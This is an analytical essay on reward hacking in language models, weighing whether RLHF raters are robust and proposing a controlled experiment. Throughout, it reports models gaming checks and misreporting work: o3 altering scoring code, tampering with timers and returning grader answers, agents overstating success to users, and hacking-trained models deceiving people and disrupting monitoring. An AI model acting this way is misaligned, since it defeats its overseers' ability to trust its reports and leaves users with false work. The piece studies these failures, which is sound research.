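The late start fits the idea that some exploits take time to learn. But the exploit was mild, because anyone who reads the answer can see that it is a list. Some answers presented the list as a rule, which is closer to misrepresentation. A rater who understood the puzzle would probably reject a plain list, so the exploit would be less likely to get past a human check than the automatic one.

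Weak checks don't always have this effect. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on 250 short programming tasks. Some runs used the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and others used about a hundred extra tests per task. The runs were otherwise identical and lasted 400 steps.

The original tests often accepted wrong programs. In one model's runs, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the extra tests and judged about 48% of them, after weighting, to be wrong. The rest failed because of problems with the extra tests or couldn't be confirmed as wrong. Yet the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests didn't grow with training in two of the models and fell in the third. Doubling the length of training made no difference. The models had written the same wrong programs before training,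 and Zhang found no sign that they had learned to exploit the tests.

This may be because listing the answers works on every train puzzle, so a model can learn the trick on one and use it on all the others, whereas a wrong program that passes three tests is useful only for that task. Capability may also matter, since Zhang's models were very small. Either way, reward hacking requires a trick that the policy can find and reuse, not just a grader that often accepts bad work. Human raters' mistakes should likewise matter less if they follow no pattern that a policy can learn.

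### Automatic checks with tools

Severe hacks became common in reports about models that can run programs and edit files. In June 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. In METR's tests on programming and AI research tasks, OpenAI's o3 altered the code that scored it, tampered with the timer that measured its speed, or found the correct answer in the scoring system and returned it as its own.

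METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of roughly 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 reward hacked in every run. One possible reason for the higher rate is that o3 could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to try.

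The model's access to the grader could explain the difference, whereas its training and capability can't, because the model was the same in both cases. METR warns that the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and that the software connecting the model to the tasks differed.

o3 seems to have understood what it was doing. After one of these hacks, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it said no every time. Instructions hardly helped. On one task, o3 planned to hack in 80% of first attempts with the ordinary prompt and in 80% when the prompt also asked it not to cheat.

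METR notes that its tasks are probably more like the environments where developers train models to get high scores than those where they use RLHF. It says more RLHF-style training in a wider range of situations might remove the reward hacking. But it also expects similar hacks wherever training rewards a model for convincing a judge, which would include RLHF.

By September 2026 there were many more cases. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites a METR finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of programming tasks. When developers block one way to cheat, agents often look for another. In the review's most serious case, from July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

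The review also cites evidence that training length matters. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, trained a version of o3 in situations where what the user wanted conflicted with what the grader would reward. The model already strongly favoured the grader, and this preference grew as training continued. This supports the premise that more optimization makes a model favour its grader more, though only for a model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning.

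More capable models don't consistently hack more often. Rogero reports that two comparisons found more hacking in more capable models, each with one developer's models as an exception, while a third found less. He is more confident that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. Lower capability may therefore explain why earlier models didn't carry out elaborate schemes, but it can't explain why they seldom told simple lies, which take little skill.

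False reports also reach ordinary users. Rogero cites a study by Transluce, an AI research group, of real conversations with programming agents. It found that the agents often overstated their success and weakened the user's ability to check the work. Nearly 2% of the conversations contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. We can learn little about raters from this study, because its users, though human, didn't supply the reward.

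The strongest hint about the setting comes from a 2025 study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Rogero summarizes. Models that had learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF then removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

So a model can look well behaved in conversation and still hack severely when working on a project. If this holds more widely, chatbots have a clean record partly because people were looking at conversations. The result can also be read in the raters' favour, since human feedback did remove bad behaviour from the kind of conversation it covered. It failed on complex tasks unlike those conversations, but feedback on such tasks might have worked too.

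The setting explanation fits the tampering cases best. Tampering appears when models can reach their graders, and one model did it far more often where the grader was in plain view. False reports are harder to attribute to one cause, because they need no tools and the models that now make them differ from early chatbots in their rewards, length of training, capability and kind of work.

### Why mild hacking is weak evidence about raters

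If RLHF training runs ended early, policies were never optimized very hard against human raters' judgments, and we would expect reward hacking to stay mild whether the raters were robust or gullible. In that case, RLHF's good record doesn't show that the raters were robust.

The one-in-a-million exploit shows how little a short run can reveal. Suppose the exploit is a lie about completed work. Gullible raters always reward it, robust raters never do, and one reward is enough for the policy to learn it. Before seeing any evidence, an observer thinks each kind of rater equally likely. A run of 250,000 answers then produces no severe hacking. With robust raters this was certain, and with gullible ones it had a 78% chance, because the lie probably never came up. The probability that the raters are robust rises only from 50% to

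$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.78} \approx 56\%$$

If a run of 5 million answers had ended the same way, the probability would be above 99%. The exact figures depend on the simplifying assumptions, but the same clean result is much stronger evidence after a long run than after a short one.

This doesn't make the limit explanation true, because we couldn't tell from short runs whether the raters were gullible or robust. The absence of severe hacking in those runs therefore doesn't support the claim that longer RLHF would have produced it.

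The raters did face some tests. Anthropic's and Meta's raters judged successively improved policies, so they saw more than the output of a single short run. In 2025, ChatGPT's users failed to catch its flattery. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment seemed to show raters failing under stronger optimization, but Chandna and colleagues' objections to its setup make it hard to rely on.

### The missing experiment

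None of these studies varies the source of the reward and the presence of tools separately while holding the length of training fixed. Doing so would require four groups of runs, all starting from the same model and using the same tasks.

| | No tools | Tools and access to the visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on human comparisons | Ordinary chat RLHF | RLHF for an agent |
| Automatic tests as the reward | Training on written programs only | Training a programming agent |

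Programming tasks would suit all four. The model would submit a program and a short report of how it checked the program. A larger set of hidden tests would show whether the program was right, and a complete log would show whether the report was true. The starting model should have had little earlier reinforcement learning, because it might otherwise carry over hacks it learned there.

Each group would have to train on the same number of answers, with measurements at perhaps 250,000, 5 million and 50 million. The researchers would need to update the human comparisons regularly, because a fixed reward model would probably fail long before the end. Updating only the human-trained groups would bias the comparison against the tests, so the researchers should also repair the tests as they discover exploits, or run a version in which neither the reward model nor the tests change.

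If severe hacks appeared in the human-trained groups only after millions of answers, that would strongly support the limit explanation. If those groups never cheated but the groups with automatic tests did, the raters would explain the difference. If tampering appeared in both groups with tools at about the same time, the setting would matter most. Repeating the experiment with a larger model would test the effect of capability.

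The researchers would also have to decide what the raters can see. In a setting with tools, raters could read only the final report, or the log as well. If the policy lied when raters saw only the report, but not when they also saw the log, that would show that the raters' strength depends on their access to evidence.

Some of the methods already exist. Zhang fixed the main comparisons and criteria in advance and changed only the tests. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a policy every 20 steps with both its training judge and a stronger judge from another family of models, and treats a growing gap between their scores as the sign of hacking. A constant bias in either judge can't produce a growing gap. This method would help detect flaws in quality, but detecting false reports reliably would require the logs.

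Researchers also have to check many answers to detect rare hacks. If they examine 10,000 answers and find no severe hack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a widely used model could produce many severe hacks.

The full experiment would be expensive, mainly because of the human comparisons and the longest runs. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* suggests a cheaper start: comparing reasoning models with the models they were trained from, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on tasks that neither was trained on. That would measure the overall effect of the extra training, but it couldn't separate the effect of the training's length from that of the kind of reward.
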